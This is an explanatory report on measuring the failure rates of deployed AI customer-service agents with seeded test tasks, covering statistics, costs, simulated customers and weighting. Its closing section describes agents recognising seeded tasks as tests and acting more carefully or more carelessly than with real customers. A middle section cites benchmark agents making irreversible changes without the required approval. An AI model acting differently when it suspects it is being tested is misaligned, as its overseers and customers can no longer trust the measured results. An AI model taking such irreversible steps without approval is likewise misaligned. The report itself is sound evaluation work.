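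The organisers concluded that AI customer service has to move from answering questions to completing customers' requests. They also want companies to carry customers' information over from the website or chatbot to phone calls, so that customers don't have to start again. The head of the firm that ran the tests said many companies, short of staff, had focused on digital features and left customers stuck in complicated menus with their problems unsolved.

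This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The article relies on the organisers' announcement and gives no failure rate for the AI channels, no list of tasks and no account of how the shoppers scored them. The 6% is the share of companies that won the top award, so the other 94% didn't necessarily fail. Readers can't tell whether the shoppers checked results or mainly conduct, as in most mystery shopping, without knowing which tasks had a single correct outcome.

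### Few regular checks, and a missing comparison

Regular known-answer checks on live agents seem uncommon. A team needs tasks with expected outputs before it can seed them, and most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had none. Salesforce's regular test of its own help agent is an exception.

It would be especially useful for a shop to place seeded refund requests at random among organic ones, have people check a random sample of the organic requests from the same days, and compare the two failure rates. If the agent failed on 6% of the seeded requests and 9% of the organic ones, the shop would know roughly how far its seeded tasks underestimate the agent's failure rate. No published study of this kind was found.

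## How many seeded tasks are needed, and what do they cost?

To distinguish a 6% failure rate on seeded refund requests from a 9% failure rate on organic ones, a shop would need about 1,200 runs of each kind. Other aims require as few as 18 runs or as many as half a million. The calculations for the first three aims assume that runs are independent, meaning that one run's result doesn't help predict another's.

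### Estimating a rate

For a simple estimate of how often the agent succeeds or fails, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n the number of runs. If an agent succeeds in 58% of 50 runs, the margin is about ±14 percentage points, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 72%. With 655 runs, the margin shrinks to about ±4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

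When failures are rare, the margin is smaller in percentage points but can still be large compared with the failure rate. For 12 failures in 200 runs (6%), the exact 95% interval runs from about 3% to 10%. A deployer also needs a full sample for each stratum it wants to report on. To get a margin of ±4 points for refunds, address changes and cancellations separately, the shop would need more than 655 runs in total.

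### Bounding a rare failure

Sometimes no run fails. The true failure rate is then probably low but not necessarily zero, and the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is just under 1%. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. Statisticians often estimate this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of runs. The estimate is almost the same as the exact answer for 300 runs but is poor for very small samples. *No Task Fails Every Time* points out that for five runs without a failure, 3/n gives 60%, while the exact formula gives 45%.

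Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The test is also hard to pass. An agent that fails on 0.5% of tasks, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps going until the agent completes 300 runs in a row without a failure will eventually get that result from any agent that sometimes works. With an agent that fails on 1% of tasks, this takes about 1,900 runs on average.

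In practice, developers look at results as they arrive, fix what they find and then decide whether to continue. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to put an upper limit on the chance that the next run will contain a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. The method builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which has long been used to estimate the chance that the next animal seen will belong to a new species. It divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If 1,000 runs have turned up six kinds of failure exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next run brings a new kind is about 0.6%.

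Li and colleagues' basic method assumes that the test tasks come from the same mix as real tasks. They also describe a version for when the two mixes differ, but no calculation can reveal a failure that the test tasks never trigger.

### Detecting a change

To find out whether an agent has become worse, the tester compares two periods. The number of runs needed in each is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

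where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after. The factor 7.85 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

Distinguishing a success rate of 58% from one of 54% takes about 2,400 runs in each period. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 6% to 15% takes only about 180, because the change is more than twice as large and the measured rate varies less between samples when failures are rare.

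The MarginLab tracker's creator estimated that 50 runs a day would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, or $2 to $3 per run, although his subscription costs him less. At that rate, each period of 2,400 runs would cost $4,800 to $7,200, and both periods together about $10,000 to $14,000. At 50 runs a day, each period would also last 48 days, whereas the bug that erased Claude Code's earlier reasoning was fixed after 15 days.

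A tester who wants an answer sooner must run more tasks per day or settle for detecting only larger changes. A daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce about 18 of them a year, so checking the results every day isn't a reliable way to get an answer sooner.

### Touching a fault in part of the system

Some faults affect only part of the system, such as one group of servers. If a fault affects a share f of requests, the number of independent requests needed for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once is

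n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

The 2025 routing bug at Anthropic initially affected 0.8% of requests, so a tester would have needed to send 373 requests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. At its worst, the bug affected 16% of requests, so 18 would have been enough.

But a request that hits a fault may still succeed, and if it fails, the tester may mistake it for one of the agent's ordinary failures. Suppose an agent normally fails on 10% of tasks, and on 30% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.16%, and detecting that rise takes about 556,000 runs in each period. If 16% of requests go there, the overall rate rises to 13.2%, and about 1,600 runs in each period are enough.

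Records of which server handled each request would help a lot, because the tester could then compare failure rates on the two types of server directly. That comparison takes about 60 runs on each type. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the tester would need about 7,500 requests to get 60 misrouted ones.

The figure of 373 also holds only if each request has an independent chance of meeting the fault. In the routing bug, follow-up messages usually went to the same server. If a tester sends 373 requests in 20 long sessions and every session stays on one server, the tester gets only 20 independent chances, and the probability of meeting the fault falls from 95% to 15%. This is another reason to give each seeded task its own session and account.

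### Why many tasks are better than many repeats

Repeating tasks is a cheap way to get more runs, but the runs aren't independent. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, because the task is hard for that agent. The within-task correlation, ρ, measures the strength of this tendency. A repeat is as informative as a new task at ρ = 0 and adds no information at ρ = 1, where the agent always gets the same result on a given task.

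With N tasks and R runs of each, the equivalent number of independent runs is

effective runs = N × R / (1 + (R − 1) × ρ)

If a tester runs 30 tasks 10 times each and the correlation ρ between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 300 runs give only as much information as about 55 independent ones. At a success rate of 58%, the margin of error is about ±13 points, but a tester who ignored the correlation would report less than ±6. Even unlimited repeats of these 30 tasks would give no more information than 60 independent runs.

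A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. *No Task Fails Every Time* cites 0.48 for ClawsBench, a set of simulated office tasks.

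*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 for programming problems. Sixteen models each attempted 99 problems five times. In about 80% of cases, a model passed a problem all five times or failed it all five times. Treating all the runs as independent made the interval for new problems half as wide as it should have been.

With a fixed number of runs, a tester who wants to estimate the overall rate should therefore use as many tasks as possible. In a 400-run example from Mustahsan and colleagues, using 100 tasks four times each instead of 10 tasks 40 times each reduces the standard error by 68%. They assume a correlation of about 0.83, higher than any they measured on GAIA, but the reduction is still 65% at a correlation of 0.5.

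Correlation helps, however, when a tester uses the same tasks before and after a change. An unusually hard task then lowers both scores, so only the variation between runs of the same task adds noise to the comparison. The number of runs needed is the earlier figure multiplied by 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, detecting the drop from 58% to 54% takes about 1,200 runs in each period instead of 2,400, which halves the cost.

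The result applies only to the seeded tasks used, so a fault that affects other requests can go unnoticed. A live agent should also receive new variants of each task, and differences between the variants reduce the saving.

### Failures that come and go

Repeating a task is more useful when a failure is intermittent, because a single run will probably miss it. *No Task Fails Every Time* tested nine models on simulated business tasks, up to 32 times each. In one task, the model needed an advisory board's approval before making a change that could not be properly undone. On that task, DeepSeek V3.2 caused damage in 4 of 32 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32. No model caused damage in every run of any task.

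A task that fails in 4 of 32 runs passes a single check seven times in eight. A tester needs 23 runs at that failure rate, or 18 at the rate for Opus 4.6, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If a developer changes the agent's instructions to fix such a task and it then passes once, that pass is almost no evidence that the change worked, because the task usually passed before the change too.

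Across 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. For five combinations involving models held out for a later test, the figure was 57.5%. Both numbers come from small samples, and the tasks were designed to cause damage some of the time. The results show that damage can be intermittent, but they don't measure how common intermittent damage is among customers' tasks.

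Running many different tasks once each still gives a good estimate of the overall failure rate. If every refund request has a one-in-eight chance of failing, 300 different requests will produce about 38 failures. But the tester can't tell from single runs whether one task in eight always fails or every task fails one time in eight. The two patterns may need different repairs, since the first suggests a missing rule and the second suggests that the agent applies a rule unreliably.

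Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with a score for outcome consistency. For each task, they calculate (2s − 1)², where s is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and then average over the tasks. The score is 1 if every task always ends the same way and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. A task that fails in 4 of 32 runs scores 0.56. With only one run per task, the score is always 1, however consistent or inconsistent the agent is.

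A sensible plan for a shop is to run most tasks once or a few times, and to run the few where a mistake would do serious damage at least 20 times each. A request that could lead the agent to delete an account is one such task.

### What tasks and runs cost

Writing and checking tasks can take much longer than running them. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on ordinary computers, professional annotators and reviewers spent an average of 7.15 hours per recorded task. Designing and recording the task took four of those hours, and review took most of the rest. The original estimate for all 850 tasks was 1,960 hours, but the total came to almost 6,100, partly because of extra rounds of review. At the upper end, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that developers who maintain the software spent more than 40 hours per programming task.

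Answer keys for shorter tasks are cheaper. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes testing an agent that turns recordings of medical appointments into entries in a patient's chart. Clinicians took about 18 minutes to write and check each set of scoring criteria, at a cost of about $29.50. A language model produced a set for about two cents, but a tester would still have to pay someone to check whether the model's criteria were right.

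The cost of running an agent varies even more. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), 184 runs of an agent that operates a computer cost about $260, or $1.40 each, and automatic judging added about 65 cents per run. Testing one version of Shah and colleagues' agent cost about $3,600 for more than 8,000 notes, or roughly 44 cents per note, including scoring.

Long programming jobs with the most expensive models are at the high end of the cost range. *UserSWE* (2026) reports average agent costs per task of 4.3 yuan for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 264 for GPT-6 Astra and 711 for Claude Fable 5.1, or about $0.60, $38 and $100 at seven yuan to the dollar. With Claude Fable 5.1, the 2,400 runs needed to detect a four-point change would cost about $240,000 in each period.

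A shop can often check results against a payment ledger for almost nothing instead of paying for a judge. It still has to pay for the model that plays the customer, the programs that create test accounts and clean up after each run, and the staff time spent on escalated tests. It must also replace tasks that have leaked into training data or that developers have used to tune the agent.

### Dividing a budget between new tasks and repeats

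The best number of repeats depends on how much a new task costs compared with another run. Zhou and colleagues give a formula, which in terms of the within-task correlation is

best number of runs per task = √[((1 − ρ) / ρ) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)]

Suppose the shop has $10,000 for tasks and runs. A new task takes two hours to write and check at $50 an hour, so it costs $100. Each run costs $3, and the correlation is 0.5. The formula gives √33, or about six runs per task. The table shows the margins of error for this and other ways to spend the money, for an agent that fails on about 10% of tasks.

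| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Effective runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 1 | 97 | 97 | ±6.0 points |
| 91 | 3 | 273 | 137 | ±5.0 points |
| 84 | 6 | 504 | 144 | ±4.9 points |
| 76 | 10 | 760 | 138 | ±5.0 points |
| 30 | 77 | 2,310 | 59 | ±7.6 points |

Anything from three to ten runs per task gives nearly the same precision, so the shop doesn't need an exact figure for the correlation. Spending most of the money on repeats of 30 tasks gives the worst result, even though it produces the most runs. If a program can generate truly different tasks for a few cents each, the formula gives less than one run per task, so the shop should run each task once. Variants of one refund template don't count as different, because an agent that misunderstands the refund rule will tend to fail on all of them.

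A tester who doesn't know the correlation can start with two or three runs of each task, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. Repeating only some of the tasks may be enough. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had a budget of 1,100 runs for 880 programming tasks. They ran each task once and a random 220 a second time. The share of pairs with different results showed how much a task's result varies between runs. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this method gave a narrower interval than choosing the 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The interval applies only to those 880 tasks, so the method is best for tracking a fixed set.

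The tester can also decide on repeats as the results come in. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a program that repeats tasks whose results are still uncertain until the estimates are precise enough. In a test with 200 tasks and 10 planned runs of each, the program cut 57% to 97% of the runs without changing the overall conclusions. A tester who had planned only one or two runs per task would have much less to cut.

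### The whole bill, compared with expert review

The plan with 84 tasks and 504 runs costs more than $10,000 once the shop includes all other costs. The estimates below assume that staff time costs $50 an hour and that the agent fails 10% of the seeded tasks and escalates another 10%.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking tasks | 84 tasks, two hours each | $8,400 |
| Model use | 504 runs at $3 | $1,500 |
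| Test accounts and clean-up programs | 24 hours of programming, once | $1,200 |
| Staff time on escalated tests | 50 cases, 10 minutes each | $400 |
| Auditing recorded failures | 50 runs, 20 minutes each | $800 |
| Replacing leaked tasks | 17 tasks a year | $1,700 |
| Total for the first year, with one round of tests | | $14,000 |

The shop could instead pay experts to check organic runs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a person needed 24 to 36 minutes to review each conversation between a customer and a retail or telecom agent. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a similar figure, a rough internal estimate that three people rating the same 100 five-minute conversations need about 35 hours, or 21 minutes of work per conversation.

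At half an hour per run and $50 an hour, $14,000 would pay for expert reviews of 560 organic runs. If these runs came from different customers with different requests, the margin of error would be about ±2.5 points, roughly half that of the seeded tasks. On these assumptions, expert review is better value for a single estimate of the failure rate, and it measures performance on real requests.

Seeding becomes cheaper than expert review once the shop tests the agent again. Another 504 seeded runs cost about $2,700, because the tasks and programs already exist, while reviewing another 504 organic runs costs $12,600. With one round every three months, seeding costs about $22,000 in the first year and expert review about $50,000. Using the same seeded tasks each time also lets the shop detect smaller changes.

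These figures don't account for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly fault even 2% of correct runs, the shop can't use their verdicts to show that its agent fails less than 1% of the time.

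## Do results on seeded tasks hold for real users' tasks?

An agent that fails 6% of seeded refund requests may fail a higher or lower share of real customers' refund requests. The tester may have seeded too many requests of one type and too few of another. Within a type, the seeded requests may be easier or harder than real ones. The simulated customer may behave differently from a real one, and her account probably has a shorter history. The tester can also seed only tasks with a checkable answer, while customers' requests aren't limited to those.

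### The mix of tasks

An unrepresentative mix is the easiest of these problems to repair. Suppose the shop seeds 100 questions about the status of an order, 100 refund requests and 100 disputes over a charge. The agent fails 42 of the 300, or 14%. But customers ask about the status of an order far more often than they dispute a charge, so the tester weights each stratum's failure rate by its share of organic requests:

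weighted failure rate = Σ (organic share × seeded failure rate)

| Stratum | Seeded failures | Organic share | Contribution to the weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 2 of 100 | 60% | 1.2 points |
| Refunds | 10 of 100 | 30% | 3.0 points |
| Disputes | 30 of 100 | 10% | 3.0 points |
| Total | 42 of 300 | 100% | 7.2% |

The raw rate was almost twice as high because disputes made up a third of the seeded requests but only a tenth of real users' requests.

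Seeding equal numbers was still a reasonable choice. The weighted rate has a margin of error of about ±2.6 points. If the tester had copied the organic mix and sent 180, 90 and 30 requests, the margin would have been similar, about ±2.8 points. But with 30 disputes, the failure rate for disputes alone would have had a margin of ±16 points instead of ±9.

Weighting corrects only the proportions of task types. If real users' refund requests fail 20% of the time, the true overall rate is 10.2%, but the weighted rate is still 7.2%. No choice of weights can reveal the difference, because the seeded tasks don't include the harder refund requests.

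Dividing tasks into finer strata helps if the tester knows what makes the organic requests harder. For example, half of the organic refund requests might involve orders paid for partly with a gift card, and the agent might fail 30% of those and 10% of the rest. The tester can then seed both kinds and weight them separately. But somebody first has to notice the problem with gift cards, and the seeded tasks can't reveal it if none of them involves a gift card.

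### Difficulty within a type

Tasks with the same label can differ greatly. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice studied agents that resolve issues (reported bugs and requests for improvements) in open-source software. Human developers had changed over 500 lines of code on average for the tasks in the earlier study, but only about 17 for those in the later one, which came from SWE-bench Verified. A tester who put all issue-resolving tasks in a single stratum would treat these as the same kind of task.

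The difficulty of users' tasks can also change over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a model to estimate what each job would have cost on a freelance marketplace. Over those seven months, the average estimate rose by about 32% for fixing code and 43% for building something new. Anthropic calls these estimates coarse, and an expensive job isn't always a hard one, but the rise suggests that people give an agent bigger jobs as it improves. A fixed set of seeded tasks would then become easier relative to users' tasks, and a falling failure rate on that set would exaggerate the improvement users experience.

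### Simulated customers and real ones

In most seeded conversations, a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared models with people in this role. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with three people for each task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 different models as the customer. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, handled all the runs. It succeeded in 63.6% of the runs with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, including one with which it succeeded in 77.8% of runs. A tester using that model would have measured a failure rate of 22% instead of 36%.

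The simulated customers were easier to serve. In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer returning an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those and later could not say which order it was. GPT-4o wrote in complete sentences and confirmed the item, order number and refund method in one message. The person took eight turns and GPT-4o took three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages contained three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and moved on to a different request.

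Some of the difference in success rates may be due to participants' mistakes. Participants worked from a written brief, and someone who overlooked a detail could end up with the wrong final record even though the agent did everything she asked. A customer returning her own air purifier is less likely to forget what she wants. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove conversations in which participants had played their part badly, but it won't have caught every mistake.

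A simulator can also write very differently from people and still give a similar failure rate. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands by difficulty and calculated the average difference in the agent's success rate within a band. The difference was 8.1 percentage points between different groups of people, 9.6 between people and GPT-4o, and 17.2 between people and the newer GPT-5.1. A tester should therefore choose a simulator by comparing the agent's results with those from real people, because a newer model or more natural wording doesn't guarantee a better match.

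Prompting the simulator to be more realistic may not help. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but the difference in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

Real customers also give up. In Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer*, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a study by Liang Chen of 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Customers who didn't buy showed resistance in 25.1% of the real conversations but only 13.5% of the simulated ones, where they were more likely to keep deliberating. When Chen told the simulators that they could break off, they also became more resistant when playing customers who had bought. Seeded tasks in which the customer patiently answers every question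 will similarly miss failures that occur because a real customer leaves halfway through.

A rough match between simulated and real users may be enough for some purposes. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's live assistant, Rufus, then gave a model each person's profile and the same shopping tasks. The simulated shoppers usually made the same decision as the real ones on whether to buy, but only about 2% chose the same product. Two people with the same brief might also choose different products, so the 2% is weaker evidence against the simulation than it seems. These simulators might work for testing whether customers can complete a purchase, but would not for testing which products the assistant leads them to.

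The results also depend on who the customers are. Zhou and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, most of whom spoke English as their first language. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a study that also ran τ-bench tasks with people in India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in each group. A shop that sells in several countries would need a comparison for each main group of customers.

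An agent's success may also depend on the user's expertise. In Anthropic's analysis, novices achieved "verified success" in 15% of their coding sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. Verified success requires evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit approval. The analysis compared users doing the same kind of work on the same subject, with tasks of similar value. However, Claude judged both expertise and outcome from the same transcript, so a user whose session went badly may have been rated a novice for that reason. If the effect is real, it is a problem for seeding, because a tester who has just studied the returns policy will describe a refund request more precisely than most customers would.

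There is less evidence on how a customer's history affects results. A test account usually has one or two orders, whereas a customer of ten years may have three addresses, an unused voucher and an earlier dispute about the same product. The longer history gives the agent more records to search and more chances to pick the wrong one. Testers can make seeded accounts equally untidy by copying the structure of real accounts and inventing the names and goods.

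### Tasks with a checkable answer

Some organic requests have no answer a tester could write down beforehand. Suppose such requests make up a quarter of the shop's traffic, and the agent fails 7.2% of the rest. Its overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 5.4%, if it handles all the uncheckable requests well, to 30.4%, if it fails them all. Both extremes are unlikely, but seeding more tasks can't narrow this range.

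The agent may well do worse on requests that a program can't score. METR's *Research Update* points out that developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can score, so models may be better at those than at others. METR also suspects that issues with many automatic tests are more clearly defined than the average issue.

An answer key may cover only part of what the user needs. In its earlier study, METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none ready for use. Only one of the four had a fault in its main function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each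 of the four, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on such a task.

The later study was larger and used better reviewers. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 solutions by five models and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human solutions, so METR expressed the models' scores as a percentage of the human ones. After this adjustment, the models' approval rate was still about 24 points lower than their pass rate on automatic tests. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

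The rejected half includes solutions that maintainers turned down for poor style, not only ones that didn't work. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, which a human developer would have had. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. A refund has fewer unwritten requirements than a piece of software, so the gap should be smaller for the shop's agent.

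Results on seeded tasks may still differ considerably from results on real users' tasks, because customers can judge success differently from the answer key. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged 33% of the runs that passed τ-bench's automatic check to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of the runs that failed it to be successful. Some of these disagreements come from errors in τ-bench's keys. Others arise because a customer can be happy with a refund that the policy forbids, so customers' verdicts can't simply replace the key.

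### How postal services choose their test letters

Postal regulators have dealt with unrepresentative tests for more than twenty years. Under EU law, at least 85% of priority letters between member states must arrive within three days and 97% within five. Nobody knows when most ordinary letters were posted, so the measurement uses test letters that a panel of volunteers and businesses sends and receives (Kobus and Raudszus, 2017). The European standard EN 13850 specifies the method so that a postal service can't meet its target just because the panel sends letters that are easy to deliver.

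The standard's first edition, published by the Slovenian standards institute as SIST (2004), already required test letters to be representative of real mail and included weights based on real mail data. The current edition has a more detailed procedure, as the contents of BSI's *BS EN 13850:2020* (2020) show. The organisers first estimate how much real mail flows between areas, either by studying real letters or from the postal service's own data. They then look for discriminant characteristics, which are those associated with significant differences in delivery time (SIST, 2020). Candidates include a letter's size, its weight and how the sender posts it. The organisers use the characteristics they find to design the sample and weight the results.

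The standard also caps the weights for each characteristic and each letter. Otherwise a few letters of a rare kind could dominate the result, although capping their weight leaves some of the imbalance uncorrected. If the organisers base their design on anything other than measured mail flows, any claim that the results are representative must refer to that basis. This rule would suit agent testing particularly well. A deployer following it could report a 7.2% failure rate "for the request types of March 2026", but not for its customers in general.

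Weighting can go wrong. Royal Mail Wholesale's *Access Quality of Service Reporting Errors* describes how Spectos, which measured Royal Mail's performance, allocated too many test items to customers with little mail, making the national figure wrong. Some panel members had also posted economy items that Spectos counted as standard, and vice versa. The shop could make a similar mistake if it misclassified disputes as refund requests when calculating the organic shares.

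Outside audits can uncover such problems. Belgium's postal regulator, BIPT, found that the system measuring the performance of bpost, the national postal service, did not fully comply with European standards. BIPT then sent 400 test items of its own in each of three mail categories (*Communication of 12 February 2026 regarding a delivery time study*, 2026).

A deployer would need to count its organic tasks by type. This is easier than counting letters is for a postal service, because the deployer has a record of every request. A model can sort a month's requests into types, and a person can check a random sample of the model's decisions.

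Anthropic has published such data for coding sessions. A model read each session and assigned it to one of nine kinds of work, and Anthropic compared the results with automatic records of whether any code had changed. From October 2025 to April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing code fell from 33% to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. A tester who used the October shares in April would have given fixing code about 1.7 times its proper weight. The analysis excludes sessions in which no person was interacting with the agent, which Anthropic says are a substantial part of all use, so a tester would need separate shares for those.

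Identifying the characteristics that matter is harder. Only a limited number of things affect how fast a letter travels, but an agent's success can depend on almost anything in the request or the account, such as a gift card or two problems in one message. To discover some of these characteristics, the shop needs experts to check some organic runs so that it can compare those that failed with those that succeeded.

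### Correcting seeded results with organic ones

Postal services have also considered measuring more real mail. The tests of cross-border letters used about 66,000 test letters a year when CEN (2019), the European standards committee, examined whether images and tracking data from real letters could supplement or replace them. For an agent, the equivalent is to have experts label a random sample of organic runs as correct or failed. In each stratum, the shop then calculates

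gap = organic failure rate − seeded failure rate

and uses it to correct later rounds of seeded tasks:

corrected failure rate = Σ organic share × (new seeded failure rate + gap)

This correction has no effect in the round in which the shop measures the gap, because the formula adds the seeded rate and then subtracts it, leaving only the organic rate. The seeded tasks become useful in later rounds, when the shop reuses the gap on the assumption that it hasn't changed.

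Suppose 10 of 100 seeded refund requests fail, and experts find 20 failures in 100 organic ones. The gap is 10 percentage points. Three months later, 16 of 100 seeded refund requests fail, so the corrected rate is 26%. This estimate is less certain than the new seeded rate alone, because it includes the uncertainty in the gap. For one stratum, its variance is

variance = s₂(1 − s₂)/m₂ + s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ + o(1 − o)/n

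where s₁ and s₂ are the seeded failure rates in the old and new rounds, m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of seeded runs, and o is the failure rate in n labelled organic runs. The last two terms are the variance that the correction adds. In the example, they widen the margin of error from ±7 to ±12 points. If both rounds use the same tasks and the within-task correlation is 0.5, the margin is about ±10 points. To get the variance of the overall rate, the shop multiplies each stratum's variance by the square of its organic share and adds the results.

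Labelling 100 new organic refund requests would give a margin of about ±9 points without assuming anything about the gap. But at half an hour per run and $50 an hour, it would cost $2,500, compared with about $540 for another 100 seeded runs. For $540, the experts could label only about 20 organic runs, with a margin of ±19 points. Reusing the gap is therefore good value as long as it stays roughly constant.

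If the shop labels some organic runs in every round, it can instead take a weighted average of the two rates for each stratum. The weight on the seeded rate that minimises the expected squared error is

weight = Vₒ / (Vₒ + Vₛ + gap²)

where Vₒ and Vₛ are the sampling variances of the organic and seeded rates. The rest of the weight goes to the organic rate. The same number also shows how much the seeded tasks contribute. A weight of 33%, for instance, means that they reduce the expected squared error by 33% compared with using the organic sample alone. The table gives the weight when the agent fails 10% of 100 seeded refund requests.

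| Labelled organic refund requests | True gap | Best weight on the seeded rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 points | 73% |
| 30 | 10 points | 33% |
| 300 | 2 points | 21% |
| 300 | 10 points | 5% |

Seeded tasks add little when the gap is much larger than the standard error of the organic rate. In the bottom row, the standard error is 2.3 points and the gap is 10, so the shop loses little by ignoring the seeded tasks when it estimates the failure rate. But the shop never knows the true gap, and a small organic sample may show almost no gap by chance. The formula would then put too much weight on the seeded rate.

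The gap between the two rates can come from differences in difficulty, differences in users' behaviour and the agent recognising the test, and it doesn't show how much each contributes. Requests without a checkable answer have no seeded rate to correct, so for those the shop has to rely on expert labels alone.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a related design for benchmarks. Researchers would compare agents on many tasks with simulated customers, then check whether the conclusions hold when people play the customers in a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Those people would still be acting, so their results can't replace a sample of organic runs.

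### When an unrepresentative set is enough

Much of this work is unnecessary if the shop only wants to know whether its agent has become worse. If the gap stays constant, it cancels out when the shop compares two rounds.

For this purpose, a fixed set of seeded requests even has an advantage over organic runs. The organic failure rate may rise after Christmas because customers are returning gifts they didn't buy, even if the agent hasn't changed. The seeded requests stay the same, so if more of them fail, the cause is probably in the agent or the systems it uses.

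Tallam makes a similar argument in Hindustan Times. A simulator that behaves unlike real customers can still help a company choose between two versions of an agent if it reliably picks the one that does better in real conversations, but it can't show how often that version will succeed. A company can check whether the simulator's picks are reliable by comparing several pairs of versions with both simulated and real customers.

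The argument holds only if the change affects the seeded tasks. The 2026 bug that erased Claude Code's reasoning, for example, would have affected only seeded tasks with a pause of over an hour. A fixed set should therefore include at least a few tasks for each type of request and each tool, even if their proportions don't match those in real traffic.

Scores on a fixed set of tasks can also move in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In METR's later study, the pass rate on automatic tests rose about 10 percentage points a year faster from older to newer models than the maintainers' approval rate did. The evidence is weak, because the standard error was more than half the difference, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. But a gap like this is likely if developers keep tuning an agent on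 the same tasks, since they will fix the failures they can see. The shop can limit this by hiding some of the seeded tasks from its developers.

Changing the model can also change the gap between the seeded and organic failure rates. If a new model is better at following clearly written requests but no better with confused ones, the seeded rate will fall much further than the organic one. After changing the model, the shop should therefore label a new organic sample before it applies the old correction.

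## Can the agent recognise a seeded task?

The seeded and organic failure rates may differ partly because the agent recognises some seeded tasks as tests. If it checks the delivery date more carefully when it suspects a test, real customers get worse service than the results suggest. The results can also make the service look worse than it is, because an agent that thinks the shop is a simulation may be careless with refunds.

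The size of the bias depends on how many seeded tasks the agent recognises. Suppose it fails 10% of the tasks it takes for real and 2% of those it recognises. If it recognises one seeded task in twenty, the measured failure rate is 9.6%, and the tester can ignore the difference. If it recognises half of them, the measured rate is 6%. At the extreme, the agent never fails a task it recognises, and then

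true failure rate = measured failure rate / (1 − share recognised)

A measured rate of 6% would mean a true rate of 6.3% if the agent recognised 5% of the seeded tasks, and 12% if it recognised half. These figures assume that the recognised tasks are otherwise as hard as the rest.

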